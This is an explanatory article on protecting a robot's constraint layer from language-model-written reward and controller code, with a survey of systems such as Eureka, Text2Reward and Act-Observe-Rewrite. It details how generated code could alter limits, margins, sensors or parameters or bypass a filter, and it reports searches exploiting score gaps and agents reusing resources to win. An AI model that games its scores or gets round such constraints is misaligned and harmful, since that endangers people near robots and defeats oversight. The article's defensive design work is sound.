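# Keeping language-model-written controller code from editing or bypassing a robot's constraint layer

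## What is the constraint layer, and where does model-written code run?

A robot's constraint layer is the software and hardware that enforce its hard limits, such as a minimum distance from people, a top speed or a maximum contact force, regardless of the task code's commands. The task code is what gets the job done, including the formula that scores the robot's motion and the program that computes where the arm moves next. Large language models now write task code for many research robots. Some supply only a scoring formula or a few planner settings, while coding agents supply whole controllers. The constraint layer still protects people around these robots as long as the generated code cannot alter or bypass it. Whether the code can do so depends on where it runs and what else runs there.

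### From instruction to motor

A command reaches a motor in several steps. A person gives an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the cup on the shelf". A language model or a programmer turns the instruction into an objective, a formula that scores motions. An optimizer can then search for a motion that scores well while the robot runs. Alternatively, engineers can train a policy in advance, a function (usually a neural network) that maps sensor readings to actions. The optimizer or policy serves as the task controller and issues the nominal command, which is the speed, position or force it requests. The safety filter checks this command against the limits, changes it if it would break one, and passes the result on. In the last step, a tracker typically converts the planned trajectory into motor torques, as in *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a system that learns from demonstrations how to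 turn language into control.

The links run at very different speeds. In *CoRAL*, by Cicek, Er and Oguz (2026), a system for contact-heavy tasks such as flipping an object against a wall, the language model revises the objective about once a second, the planner recomputes the motion ten times a second, and the joint controller runs a thousand times a second. Du and Chan (2026) recommend this split in their survey, *Large Language Models in the Loop*, with the model as a slow supervisor that adjusts goals and constraints and a fast inner loop that keeps the machine stable. They also recommend that a runtime safety filter check every model output before execution. They add that formal safety assurances often weaken as model capabilities rise.

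Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, give the example of a model driving a car that outputs "steer left", which other software converts to a turn rate of −1 radian per second. Their filter inspects the text before this conversion, so the conversion code is part of the trusted base, meaning all the code, data and hardware that must be correct and unaltered for the constraint to hold. A filter placed just before the motors has less code after it that must be trusted.

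### Penalties and limits

Reward code scores behaviour while a policy trains, usually in simulation. In *Eureka* (2023), a language model wrote a reward function that trains a simulated humanoid to run. The function starts with forward velocity, subtracts penalties for energy use and for joints at their limits, and replaces the total with a fixed penalty if the robot is no longer upright. Cost code scores candidate motions for an optimizer while the robot runs, with lower scores being better. A typical cost in CoRAL adds the squared distance between an object and its target to penalties for each moment without contact and for large commands. The language model chooses the terms and their weights.

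The joint-limit term in the Eureka example is a soft constraint, a penalty that a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh. A hard constraint rules out a command no matter how much it would improve the objective. *Language-Guided Terrain-Adaptive Neural MPC for Autonomous Traversal of Articulated Tracked Robots* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses both in the controller of a search-and-rescue robot that climbs stairs on tracks and flippers. The controller uses model predictive control, which optimizes a short future motion, carries out its first step and then optimizes again. The soft constraints are weighted penalties that make up the objective, and the hard constraints are separate inequalities that bound the commands and the robot's state. The language model can still propose new speed bounds, which take effect after range and rate checks. A constraint can therefore be hard within the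 optimization regardless of who is allowed to change it.

An ordinary reward also adds up over time, so a minute of good behavior can offset a second of bad behavior. Pandya and colleagues instead define a margin function, the signed distance to failure, and judge a course of action by the smallest margin it reaches. Good behavior before or after a collision therefore can't offset it.

### The filter as a small optimization

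Many safety filters rest on a control barrier function, a function h of the robot's state x that is non-negative when the state is safe. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the standard theory. They write the robot's motion as

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

where u is the command, f(x) describes how the state drifts without one and g(x) how a command changes it. The two functions together form the dynamics model. The filter takes the nominal command k(x) and solves a small problem at every control step:

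choose u to minimize ‖u − k(x)‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x).

Among the commands that keep h from falling faster than the allowed rate, the filter picks the one closest to the nominal command. Ames and colleagues allow the right-hand side to be any strictly increasing function of h that is zero when h is zero. A common choice is the multiple α·h, which *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses for its filter.

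The method extends a result from the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a system stays in a safe set exactly when h does not decrease on the set's boundary. A controller that applied only this condition could drive at full speed up to the boundary and would then have to stop instantly. With the α term, the modern condition applies everywhere in the safe set and tightens as h shrinks.

Take a robot that approaches a wall at speed v and distance d, and must stay at least 0.5 m away. Set h = d − 0.5 m and α = 1 per second. The distance shrinks at rate v, so dh/dt = −v, and the condition −v ≥ −α(d − 0.5) becomes

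v ≤ α(d − 0.5).

At d = 1.5 m the limit is 1.0 m/s, so the filter turns a request for 2.0 m/s into 1.0 m/s. The same request fares as follows at other distances:

| Distance to the wall | Highest speed allowed | Command after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 2.5 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| 2.5 m | 2.0 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 m | −0.2 m/s | −0.2 m/s |

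Beyond 2.5 m the filter has no effect on this request. If the task code keeps requesting 2.0 m/s from 1.5 m onward, the gap to the line shrinks exponentially. After one second the robot is 0.87 m from the wall and moving at 0.37 m/s, and it never reaches the line at 0.5 m. In the last row, noise or a modelling error has already put the robot past the line, and the filter commands a retreat. Ames and colleagues stress that, under their conditions, a robot that leaves the safe set returns to it.

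A smaller α makes the robot slow down farther from the wall, but the convention varies between papers. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) uses the step-by-step form, in which h after the next step must be at least α times h now, with α between 0 and 1. In that form, a larger α is more cautious, and the wall example with a step of 0.1 s corresponds to α = 0.9.

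The guarantee requires that at every state some available command satisfies the inequality, and that h is not flat at the boundary of the safe set. The wall example also assumes that the robot reaches its commanded speed instantly. When the command is a force or an acceleration, it affects h only indirectly, and Ames and colleagues give an extended version for such cases. Most importantly, the proof concerns the command the motors receive and the robot's actual state, so the filter depends on its settings, dynamics model and measurements as much as on its formula.

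Limited actuators make a valid h hard to find, because a heavy machine may be unable to brake as hard as the inequality requires. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that deals with this problem on a modified F-16 fighter. The filter simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, from the current state and treats the state as safe if the manoeuvre would succeed without breaking a limit. Near the edge of the safe region, it blends the pilot's command with the manoeuvre. In fourteen test scenarios over five flights, it kept the aircraft within limits on acceleration, altitude and location, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. This is good evidence that a filter can withstand hostile commands on real hardware, but the hostile input arrived as nominal commands, the one channel that such a filter inspects.

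Other filters switch instead of blending. They let the nominal command through until a monitor predicts failure, then hand over to a fallback policy. The choice affects how well the robot works. Nakamura and colleagues had a robot arm try to pick up an open bag without spilling its contents. A switching filter prevented the spill but also kept the arm from lifting the bag. Their smoother filter raised the rate of safe, completed attempts from 38% to 80%.

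### Three places where generated code runs

Reward code runs in offline training, before the robot moves. It can affect the training environment, the experience the policy learns from and, through these, the policy itself, but it need not touch anything on the robot. *RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of robot engineering tasks for coding agents, separates training code from evaluation in a task where the agent trains a humanoid to follow recorded human movements. The agent may modify the training environment freely. It then submits the finished network with a metadata file, and the evaluator runs the network directly without importing any of the agent's training code.

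Suppose that reward code loosens a simulated copy of the wall filter, so that the policy learns to expect 2.0 m/s at 1.5 m from the wall. The robot's own filter is intact and still cuts the speed to 1.0 m/s, so the limit holds, although the policy performs worse than it did in training. This protection is lost if engineers copy the filter's settings from the training run to the robot along with the policy. It is also missing on a robot that has no filter, where the commands of the reward-trained policy go straight to the motors.

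Cost code runs inside the live control loop. CoRAL's planner samples many variations of its current plan, simulates each one, scores them with the generated cost function, and averages them, giving the best-scoring variations the most weight. It carries out the first action of the result and starts again. The generated function therefore influences every command within a fraction of a second, with no human review in between. Cicek and colleagues let the model introduce any cost term that it can build from the available states, poses and actions. After repeated failures, the model also revises the planner's estimates of mass and friction. In principle, a cost function only needs to read a few numbers and return one. But if the planner loads it as ordinary code, it shares memory with the planner, and also with the filter if the planner and filter run in the same process.

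A complete controller, or an agent with access to the robot's tools, can do the most, because it issues commands itself and may also start programs, write files and install software. In the coding environment of *CaP-X* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, the agent writes a Python program that calls perception and motion routines, and the environment runs the program to completion. One call can trigger many updates of the robot's controller. A check that only reads the program before it runs cannot intervene partway through, so any supervision during the motion has to be in the called routines or below them.

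These places are harder to separate in a working system than in theory, because a general coding agent can move between them. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight coding agents a large set of simulated robot tasks and let each agent choose how to control the robot. Another coding agent then labelled 1,489 sampled attempts. When the simulation paused while the agent was thinking, 61% of attempts sent one short batch of actions at a time and checked the sensors before sending the next. When the clock kept running, 97% used a program, and in 82% that program ran the control loop itself. Only six of the sampled attempts trained a policy, but in a separate soccer task most attempts did so once the agents had a graphics processor and a training library. All of this happened in simulation, but real robots do not pause while an agent thinks, so time pressure should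 move generated code into the fast part of their control chain too.

### Three assumptions about the author

How strong the protection must be depends on what the designer assumes about the code's author. Here, "author" means both the language model and whatever process selected the model's output for use.

The mildest assumption is that the code's author makes mistakes, such as a wrong sign, a wrong unit or a forgotten case. Du and Chan model such errors as a disturbance. The model's parameters differ from the ideal ones by some amount, large differences are improbable, and a well-behaved control law turns a bounded difference into a bounded error in the command. They offer the resulting stability argument as a design template, not a theorem. Most of the protection against mistakes comes from a filter on the commands, along with range checks and settings that a stray line of code cannot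 overwrite. Because mistakes are not targeted at a check's weak spots, a check that catches 99 faulty programs in 100 prevents nearly all of the trouble.

That arithmetic changes when a search for high scores selects the code. Suppose a search generates 500 programs that would weaken a limit, and a check misses one in a hundred. Five get through, and if the weaker limit raises the score, the search keeps them even though nobody intended it. In the soccer task of Wang and colleagues, agents without a graphics processor won only when they shared a container with the simulator, and every win reused the opponent's walking network. Ma and colleagues found a related pattern in mechanical design. Most models produced robot bases that passed the structural checks, but all nine models in the comparison scored zero on static stability with the worst-performing arm. The instructions had named all the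 required properties but not revealed the test procedures. Neither case involved tampering with a safety limit, and the design failures may be due to incompetence, but the soccer wins do show that agents will use an accessible resource when it helps them win.

A search gets as many tries as its budget allows, so protection against it has to remove the shortcut, and detection rates matter less. The limit, the measurement of violations and the score must all be kept where the candidate code cannot change them. Wang and colleagues do this for their grades by having a verifier outside the agent's container judge every attempt.

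A model that follows hostile instructions is even harder to guard against, because a person is deliberately looking for a gap in the protections. The model itself may be working properly but following the wrong text. According to *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), most planners built on language models produce a plan for any command, without separating hazardous requests from safe ones. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, reports that one method for repairing unsafe plans cut unsafe executions from over 90% to under 2.5%. That would be a good result against mistakes, but it gives less protection against an attacker who can retry. At 2.5% per attempt, the attacker has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in forty independent attempts.

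The same survey lists control barrier functions among the defences at the control level, where a limit applies to every command regardless of the wording that led to it. To protect against an attacker, the layer must hold against any program its interface accepts, including one written to disable it. This requires a boundary that the generated code has no permission or physical means to cross, and a trusted base small enough to examine closely.

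The threat a constraint layer should be designed for depends more on how the robot is deployed than on which model writes its code. If an engineer generates, reads and tests the programs for a factory cell, it is reasonable to start by guarding against mistakes. If the engineer lets an automatic loop try thousands of variants overnight and install the best one, the cell needs protection against a search that might find ways around the constraints. A delivery robot that takes requests from passers-by has to withstand hostile instructions, even if the same language model writes the code for both machines.

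## How much can generated code reach in existing systems?

Protecting the constraint layer starts with what the generated code can reach. In published systems, this ranges from a few arrays of numbers to the whole simulation, and most of the existing limits are there for speed or convenience. Limiting what a language model can read while it writes code doesn't limit what the code can reach when it runs. Hiding a file from the model makes it harder for the model to write code that uses the file, but the code can still change anything its process has permission to change.

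### Eureka's accidental barrier

In *Eureka*, a script trims a simulated environment's source code to the part that computes the robot's observations, and GPT-4 receives that part with a short description of the task. Trimming keeps the prompt short and hides the simulator's internals, so that the same prompt should work with other simulators. For the humanoid, for example, the trimmed code still names the arrays that hold the torso's position and speed, the joint angles, the upper and lower joint limits and the latest actions.

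GPT-4 then writes a function that computes the reward. The prompt restricts the function's inputs to attributes of the environment, and the example in the prompt takes only an object's position and a goal position. Both are tensors, the multi-dimensional arrays of numbers used by the machine-learning library PyTorch. The function must compile as TorchScript, a restricted form of Python. Every value in TorchScript must have a type that is fixed before the code runs, and the compiler rejects most ordinary Python objects and most of the standard library. A compiled reward function therefore can't take the whole environment as an input, and it has no ordinary way to open a file or start another program.

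This barrier is useful, but Eureka did not adopt it for safety; its prompt presents TorchScript as a matter of compatibility. For a humanoid in MuJoCo, another simulator, the researchers told the model to use NumPy, Python's standard numerical library, instead of PyTorch tensors. NumPy code does not compile as TorchScript, so this change must have removed the restriction. The generated reward function still beat the official one (a forward velocity of 7.68 against 5.92), and no one could have detected the loss of the barrier from the scores.

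A generated reward function can change its inputs even when it is compiled with TorchScript. PyTorch passes a tensor to a function by reference, without copying its data. Many tensor operations have in-place versions that overwrite this data, and TorchScript compiles those too. If a reward function halves a velocity tensor in place to rescale it, any code that reads the tensor afterwards gets half the true velocity.

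How long such a change lasts depends on which array it affects. Eureka's humanoid environment refreshes positions and velocities from the simulator at every step, which would overwrite the error. But it does not refresh the joint limits, which it uses to rescale the joint angles that the policy receives. An accidental write to the limits could therefore distort the policy's observations for the rest of the run.

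Passing copies to the function closes this gap and adds little overhead. The humanoid has 108 observations, so with 4,096 simulated robots and four bytes per number, a full copy takes about 1.8 megabytes per step, which is small for a graphics processor. The copies need to cover every array the function receives, including constants that nobody expects to change.

### Reward code with the environment in hand

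*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gave the model a broader description of the environment, as a hierarchy of Python classes that includes the robot, the objects and the functions that code can call on them. The generated program is free-form Python and can use NumPy and SciPy, a library of scientific routines. It works with the simulator's objects, which usually have functions that change them as well as functions that report their state.

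Text2Reward runs each program in an interpreter and returns any errors to the model, which cuts the error rate from 10% to near zero. This step catches crashes such as mismatched array shapes, but a program that runs without errors would pass even if it changed something it should only read. Text2Reward also has users review a video of the trained robot and its learning curve, but not the code. They can spot a robot lying on the wrong side, as happened with a four-legged robot told only to lie down, but not an altered array.

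Xie and colleagues also moved policies, but not the reward code, from simulation to a real Franka Panda arm, which picked up and stacked cubes. The transfer required minor calibration, random noise during training, and a camera system to estimate where the cubes were.

The same broad access is standard in Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's framework for training robots in simulation. In *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*, every reward term takes the whole environment object as its first argument. The terms use it to read the current and previous actions, the contact sensors, the robot's joint limits and the flags that mark an episode as ended. For example, one term that penalizes joint positions beyond the soft limits looks up those limits in the robot's data.

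By convention, the terms in this file only read the environment's data. Python does not make an object read-only when passing it to a function. The type annotation that labels the argument as an environment is for programming tools and is not enforced at runtime. This is reasonable for a library whose authors review each other's code. If a pipeline puts a model-written function in the same slot, that function gets the same access without the review.

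Later reward-design agents have added safeguards, mostly to make sure that the code runs and produces good behavior. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, which works from a text description and never shows the model the environment's source code. One model turns the description into a list of states and actions, and another writes reward functions from that list. Unit tests check that each function runs and returns output of the right type and shape. Cardenoso and Caarls left out the source code because it may be proprietary, unavailable or too complex, so its omission doesn't show what the finished function can reach.

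Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, placed the reward function inside the environment class. They prompt the model to use only existing attributes and methods and to have the function store its reward values on the environment object, so the design depends on write access. In a task where a humanoid pushes a box to a target, the sample reward function reads the box's position through the same simulator handle that the environment's reset routine uses to put the box back and move the target. The sample function copies the position data before working with it, but nothing forces the next candidate to do the same.

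Lee and colleagues compile and validate every candidate reward function before training. They also describe two earlier safety measures in related systems, namely safety instructions in the prompt and a vision-language model that filters out unsafe candidates. Such measures can improve the behavior that a reward function encourages, but they don't change the function's access to the environment.

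### A generated controller behind clamps

In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026), a model writes the controller itself. A simulated arm controlled by a Python program attempts a task. A coding agent then examines images and logs from the attempt, diagnoses what went wrong and writes a new program. The program has two parts, one that estimates object positions from camera images and one that turns the estimates into arm movements, and the agent can rewrite both.

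The method worked well on simple tasks. With Claude Code as the agent, the arm could lift a cube after three calls to the model and put a can in a bin after two, with no failures in the repeat trials. Stacking one cube on another took 20 versions and reached a 91% success rate. Kumar also tried OpenAI's Codex, which failed at all three tasks within the same number of iterations.

The system compiles and tests each new controller for the simulated arm in an isolated namespace, and returns to the previous controller if the new one fails to compile, lacks the required functions or crashes when it starts. While the arm moves, the system clamps each requested displacement to between −2 and 2 and each gripper command to between −1 and 1. If the controller raises an exception, the arm receives a zero action for that step.

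A namespace is a table that links names to objects. Suppose the surrounding program has a variable called max_step and the generated code assigns a value to the same name. With separate namespaces, the code creates its own variable and leaves the original alone. That prevents a common accident, but both pieces of code still run in one process, with the same memory, loaded libraries and file permissions. If the generated code changes an object it shares with the clamp, or a setting in a library that both have loaded, the change also affects the clamp. Kumar's list of safety mechanisms does not include a separate process or restricted file access.

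The clamps limit the size of each step, but an arm can still cover a long distance in small steps. If the largest allowed step were one centimeter, 50 steps in the same direction would move the gripper half a meter, possibly through a forbidden region. In the stacking task, all the remaining failures came from the gripper's fingers pushing the lower cube out of place, even though every command had passed through the clamps. To enforce a minimum distance, a filter would need the positions of the arm and its surroundings.

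Such a filter would also need a position estimate that the generated code can't change. During the stacking task, the agent found two errors in the vision code that had put its estimates of object positions off by 5 to 8 cm, and its corrections brought the error below 2 cm. Letting an agent rewrite perception code can therefore be useful, but a filter that used the same estimates would depend on the code it is supposed to check, and one wrong sign could shift a protected zone by several centimeters.

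The zero action is a sensible default for this arm because its commands are displacements, so a zero command keeps it where it is. On a robot that takes motor torques, zero could let a raised arm fall. Exception handling also misses endless loops, because they raise no exception. Failing closed then requires a timer outside the controller.

The agent that writes the controller needs to be checked as well as the controller. Coding assistants usually edit files and run commands in a project folder. If the clamping code is in that folder and the agent has permission to edit it, the agent can change the clamp between attempts, and a check of the controller alone won't detect the change. Systems that generate a program once from an instruction, such as Code as Policies, give the model fewer chances to do this than a loop that repeatedly edits the same project.

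### How a search selects for interference

In each iteration, Eureka samples 16 reward functions and trains a policy on each. It keeps the function whose policy scores highest and returns it to GPT-4 with training statistics. GPT-4 then writes 16 variations on that function. With five iterations per run and five runs per environment, the search can try 400 candidates per task.

Formally, Eureka looks for the reward function R that maximizes

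F(A_M(R)),

where M is the simulated world, A_M(R) is the policy that results from training on R in that world, and F is the fitness function that scores the policy. The researchers supply F, which is often as simple as distance covered or whether a door is open. The formula assumes that M and F are the same for every candidate. But in Eureka all these parts are code. If R can write to the world or to the data behind the score, the search actually maximizes

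F_R(A_{M_R}(R)),

where the subscript R marks what the candidate has changed. It can then raise the score by making the robot better, by making the world easier or by making the measurement more generous, and the score alone does not show which of these happened.

Suppose the score is a robot's running speed. Fifteen candidates don't modify the environment, and the best produces 6.0 m/s. The sixteenth has a bug that inflates the recorded distance by 20%. Its robot runs at 5.5 m/s but is logged at 6.6 m/s, so the search selects it. All 16 functions in the next round are variations on the faulty one, and many will inherit the bug.

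Most accidental writes would disrupt training and lower the score, so the search would discard them and keep those that falsely raise it. Even if only one candidate in 1,000 had a bug that falsely raised its score, a search of 400 independent candidates would include at least one about a third of the time.

Whether the search rewards interference depends largely on where the score comes from. Eureka records the fitness and the separate parts of the reward together during training, so the reward code is active in the run that produces its own score. If the finished policy were scored in a clean copy of the environment instead, a candidate that had made its training environment easier would tend to do worse, because its policy would have trained in the altered version. The search would then select against interference. The robot-engineering benchmark RLE-Bench already separates training from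 evaluation in this way.

In Lee and colleagues' agent, the candidate can affect its own score in a less obvious way. A vision-language model grades each part of the task from images of the robot, but it also receives the values that the reward function logged, with an instruction to use them as evidence. In one example, the grader cites a rise in "reward_grasp" to 1.000 as strong evidence of a successful grasp. If the function miscalculated that value, the error would count in the candidate's favor. The images offer some protection, although a grader may struggle to tell from a picture whether a gripper is holding a small plug firmly.

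LEARN-Opt gives candidates less influence over their own scores. It records the robot's states and actions, and three model-written analyzers rank the candidates from those records by majority vote. The system writes the analyzers once, after the first batch of training, and reuses them in later rounds. A candidate can't improve its rank by printing inflated reward values, but it could still do so by altering the states or actions before the system records them. The analyzers may also contain the same mistake about the task, since the same model wrote all three.

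### What the experiments have measured

There is good evidence that these searches exploit gaps between a score and what the score is meant to measure. Lee and colleagues ran Eureka's method with GPT-5 on four humanoid tasks. The benchmark's check measured task success, and GPT-4.1 rated videos of the robot for how closely it followed the instructions. Eureka's policies had a success rate of 0.52 but an instruction score of only 0.47 out of 1. Lee and colleagues' own agent, which looks at the robot's behavior during the search, scored 0.42 for success and 0.70 for following instructions.

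The box task shows how this happens. The instructions told the humanoid to stand behind the box and push it to the target, but the success check measured only whether the box ended up within 10 cm of the target. Eureka's reward led the robot to throw the box. Lee and colleagues' agent soon reached full success, but with an instruction score of 0.30, because the robot was leaning on the box with its torso. Later revisions raised the score to 0.68. A language model assigned these scores, and they cover only four tasks, but throwing the box clearly doesn't follow the instructions.

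In these cases the reward code did not change the success check, and the robot satisfied it in an unintended way. The closest parallel for a constraint layer is a robot that stays within every programmed limit and still does something dangerous. Changing the limits themselves would be a different failure, and a thrown box is only indirect evidence of how often that might happen.

Results from LEARN-Opt show how much these methods rely on selecting the best of many runs. Cardenoso and Caarls ran both LEARN-Opt and a version of Eureka for Isaac Lab ten times on each of five tasks. On average, both methods did worse than the original human-written rewards on every task. Only the best of the ten runs was competitive, and on some tasks it did far better under the random seed used in the search than under new seeds. Lee and colleagues raised the number of candidates per round from one to eight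 on two tasks, and the average success rate rose from 0.20 to 1.00. Developers therefore have a strong reason to run large searches, which also give bugs that inflate scores more chances to appear.

These experiments can't show whether generated code has interfered with a safety filter. They measured task success, speed of learning and how well behavior matched instructions. None tested whether a candidate had changed a limit, a measurement or the environment's settings, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence of how often this happens. Kumar's system comes closest to having a filter, but its results cover the controllers' success and the causes of their failures, not whether any controller altered the clamps.

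Testing for interference would take little work. Researchers could record the environment's limits and settings before and after each training run, then score the winning policy again in a fresh process without the generated code. A changed setting would be direct evidence of a write, and a large drop in the score would be reason to look for one. Until someone publishes the results of such tests, designers have better reason to rely on what the code can reach than on its record so far.

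The table compares the access each system gives generated code. The column on possible writes is inferred from how Python and PyTorch handle shared data, not from observed interference.

| System | What the code receives | Where it runs | What it could write to | What stands between it and the motors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Eureka* | Selected tensors from the environment | Simulated training, compiled as TorchScript | The tensors it receives, unless they are copies | Policy training; simulation only |
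| Text2Reward, by Xie and colleagues | Simulator objects and functions, NumPy and SciPy | Simulated training, as ordinary Python | Objects within reach and anything else its process may change | Policy training and calibration; some policies ran on a real arm |
| Reward terms in Isaac Lab | The whole environment object | Simulated training, as ordinary Python | Actions, limits, sensor data and episode flags | Policy training |
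| LEARN-Opt, by Cardenoso and Caarls | States and actions listed from a text description | Simulated training, as ordinary Python | Shared arrays and anything else its process may change | Unit tests and policy training; simulation only |
| Reward Design Agent, by Lee and colleagues | The environment object, including its success check | Simulated training, inside the environment class | The environment, the simulator's state and the reward log that the grader reads | Compilation checks and policy training; simulation only |
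| Act-Observe-Rewrite, by Kumar | Camera images and the arm's state | The live control loop of a simulated arm | Its own position estimates and shared objects in the same process | Clamps, a zero action after exceptions and the arm's joint controller; simulation only |

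## Which settings, models and measurements must be locked, and how?

In the wall example, when the robot is 1.5 m from the wall, the filter cuts a requested speed of 2.0 m/s to 1.0 m/s. The filter's trusted base includes the formula, the 0.5 m margin, α, the robot's assumed braking ability, the measured distance, the switch that turns the filter on, and the connection to the motors. Generated code that can change any of these can defeat the filter.

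In the table, only one item changes at a time. The robot has a top speed of 2.0 m/s and can brake at up to 2 m/s².

| What changes | What the robot does | Main lock |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Moves at 1.0 m/s at 1.5 m and never reaches the line at 0.5 m | |
| The margin drops from 0.5 m to 0 | Moves at 1.5 m/s at 1.5 m and slows to a halt only at the wall | Limits in a separate process, loaded from a signed file |
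| α rises from 1 to 4 per second | Keeps its full speed until 1.0 m, then brakes too late and stops at the wall | The same, with a check of α against the brakes |
| Real braking drops to 0.8 m/s², but the model still has 2 | Begins to brake at 2.5 m and stops at the wall | A cautious model that task code can't edit, and brake tests |
| The distance estimate is 1 m too large | Moves at 2.0 m/s at 1.5 m and hits the wall at 0.5 m/s | A sensor path that task code can't write to |
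| The filter is off | Hits the wall at 2.0 m/s after 0.75 s | No access to the switch for task code |
| Commands go around the filter | Hits the wall at 2.0 m/s after 0.75 s, while the filter reports normal operation | A motor driver that accepts commands only from the filter |

### Why α depends on the brakes

With the margin at zero, the limit v ≤ α(d − 0.5) becomes v ≤ αd, which gives 1.5 m/s at 1.5 m. The filter's log would look normal because the filter calculates h with the new margin, so h stays positive. A monitor needs its own copy of the original margin to detect the change.

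A change to α is harder to judge, since α looks like a tuning value. With α = 4, the filter permits 4(d − 0.5), so a robot at 2.0 m/s keeps its full speed until it is 1.0 m from the wall. From there, its speed must shrink in proportion to the remaining distance to the line, which requires a deceleration of αv, or 4 × 2.0 = 8 m/s². A robot that can brake at only 2 m/s² needs

v²/(2a) = 2.0²/(2 × 2) = 1.0 m

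to stop. It crosses the line at 1.4 m/s and comes to rest at the wall.

The required deceleration αv is greatest at top speed, so the robot can obey the filter all the way to the line only if

α ≤ a_max / v_max.

For this robot the bound is 2/2 = 1 per second, the value in the original example. If α is between 1 and 2, the robot can't slow down as quickly as the filter requires, but full braking still stops it by the line. If α is above 2, the robot crosses the line even if it brakes fully and immediately.

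The top speed, the braking limit and α therefore have to be set together. If an engineer raises the top speed to 3 m/s and leaves α at 1, the filter relies on 3 m/s² of braking, but the robot can brake at only 2 m/s². The constraint layer can prevent this by calculating α from the other two values at startup, or by not starting if the three values are inconsistent.

### Why a constant in Python is a weak lock

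Much research code for robots is in Python, where the simplest way to protect a limit is to mark it as constant with the Final label. Programming tools then report any reassignment, but the label has no effect when the program runs. A frozen data class raises an error when code assigns a new value to one of its fields, though according to Python's documentation this only emulates immutability.

Even a truly unchangeable object would not fully protect the limits. The filter finds them through a name, such as an entry in a module, and other code in the same process can make that name refer to a different object with looser limits. Code in the process can also replace the function that performs the check. A constant is still worth having because it catches careless assignments, but a search or an attacker can bypass it by either method.

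A stronger lock puts the limits and the filter in a separate process. The task code sends that process a nominal command and may read the limits, but it can't write to the process's memory as long as the operating system isolates the two processes.

A diagram of the software may not show whether this separation exists. ROS 2, a widely used open-source robotics framework, divides a robot's software into nodes that exchange messages and call each other's functions. Several nodes can run in one process to improve performance. White and Arguedas (2020), in *ROS 2 Security Enclaves*, point out that these nodes also share memory, so code in one node can use permissions meant only for another. A filter node that shares a process with a generated planner is therefore no better protected than a Python constant.

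### Parameters that other programs can set

A separate process doesn't protect the limits if it changes them on request, as ROS 2 nodes do by default. Each node keeps its settings as parameters, and according to ROS's *Parameters*, a new node automatically offers services that let other processes list, read and set them. If a filter stores its margin as an ordinary parameter, any program that can reach these services could change it.

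ROS 2 can reject such changes in several ways. A parameter's description can include a permitted range. It also has a read-only flag, which fixes the value after initialization, but ROS's *ParameterDescriptor* sets the flag to false by default. A node can also register a callback, a function that inspects each proposed change and can reject it. The read-only flag is better for a limit that stays the same during operation, because it needs no extra code that could contain a mistake. A callback suits a value that may only become stricter, such as a margin that can rise from 0.5 m to 0.8 m but not drop to 0.3 m.

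The read-only flag restricts outside requests, but not necessarily code in the node's own process. ROS's *Function rclc_set_parameter_read_only* states that a function in rclc, a ROS 2 library for C programs, can still modify read-only parameters. A design therefore needs both the flag and the separate process.

Changing several values at once creates another risk, because with the ordinary service some changes in a request may succeed while others fail. If a request raises the top speed to 3 m/s and lowers α to 0.67, and the node rejects only the new α, the robot has the higher speed with the old α. A second service applies either all the changes or none, but it does not itself check that the values fit together. The ROS design notes on parameters advise against considering, during validation, how a change would affect the performance of the node or the wider system. It is therefore better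 to check α against the brakes in the filter's own code, which can refuse to let the robot move.

The read-only flag also does not protect a parameter's starting value. ROS 2 takes initial values from the command line or from text files, so a program that can edit those files or restart the node can choose the value that the flag then protects.

### Permissions for messages and services

ROS 2 can also restrict which topics and services each program can reach. Its optional security features assign each process to an enclave, which has a certificate, a private key and a signed list of permissions. Under the principle described in *ROS 2 Access Control Policies* (White and Fazzari, 2019), a program may use a topic or service only if a rule allows it, and the program can't override or modify the rules, by accident or on purpose. If one rule allows access and another denies it, access is denied.

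For the wall filter, the rules would let the task code publish nominal commands and read the robot's state, but not call the filter's parameter services or publish on the sensor topics or the motor topic. Only the filter could publish motor commands. White and Fazzari discourage rules that match names by pattern, because a rule for all topics and services that start with a certain word might also grant access to actions, such as driving to a goal. Listing every name in full is worthwhile for a safety filter.

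These permissions control which programs may send a message but not what it contains. They can stop the task code from publishing to the motor topic, but they can't detect that the filter is sending 2.0 m/s when it should be sending 1.0.

The default settings provide none of this protection. According to the security overview from ROS, security stays off until an environment variable turns it on, even when all the required files are present. Even then, a node with faulty security files starts without security features unless a second variable is set to "Enforce", which makes the node refuse to start. ROS's *Setting access controls* shows this with a node that may publish on only one topic. If a user redirects its messages to another topic, the node doesn't start. The script that sets these variables when the robot launches is also part of the trusted base.

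In the simplest arrangement described in ROS's *Understanding the security keystore*, all processes share one enclave and one policy. This can keep outsiders off the robot's network, but it gives generated code the same permissions as the filter.

### Signed files and human approval

The files that hold the limits and permissions also need protection. A checksum is a short value calculated from a file's contents, and it almost always changes when the contents change. It can reveal accidental damage, but a program that can edit both the file and the stored checksum can make them match again. A digital signature is stronger because only someone with the private key can produce a valid one.

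ROS 2 signs its permission files, so an engineer who changes one must sign it again with the private key of the authority that issues permissions. White and Arguedas advise removing the private keys before copying the security files to the robot. A coding agent on the robot can then read the rules but not issue new ones. This doesn't protect the files if the agent works on the engineer's computer and can read the key there. ROS 2 does not sign ordinary parameter files, but a filter can check a signature on its own limits at startup and run only if it is valid.

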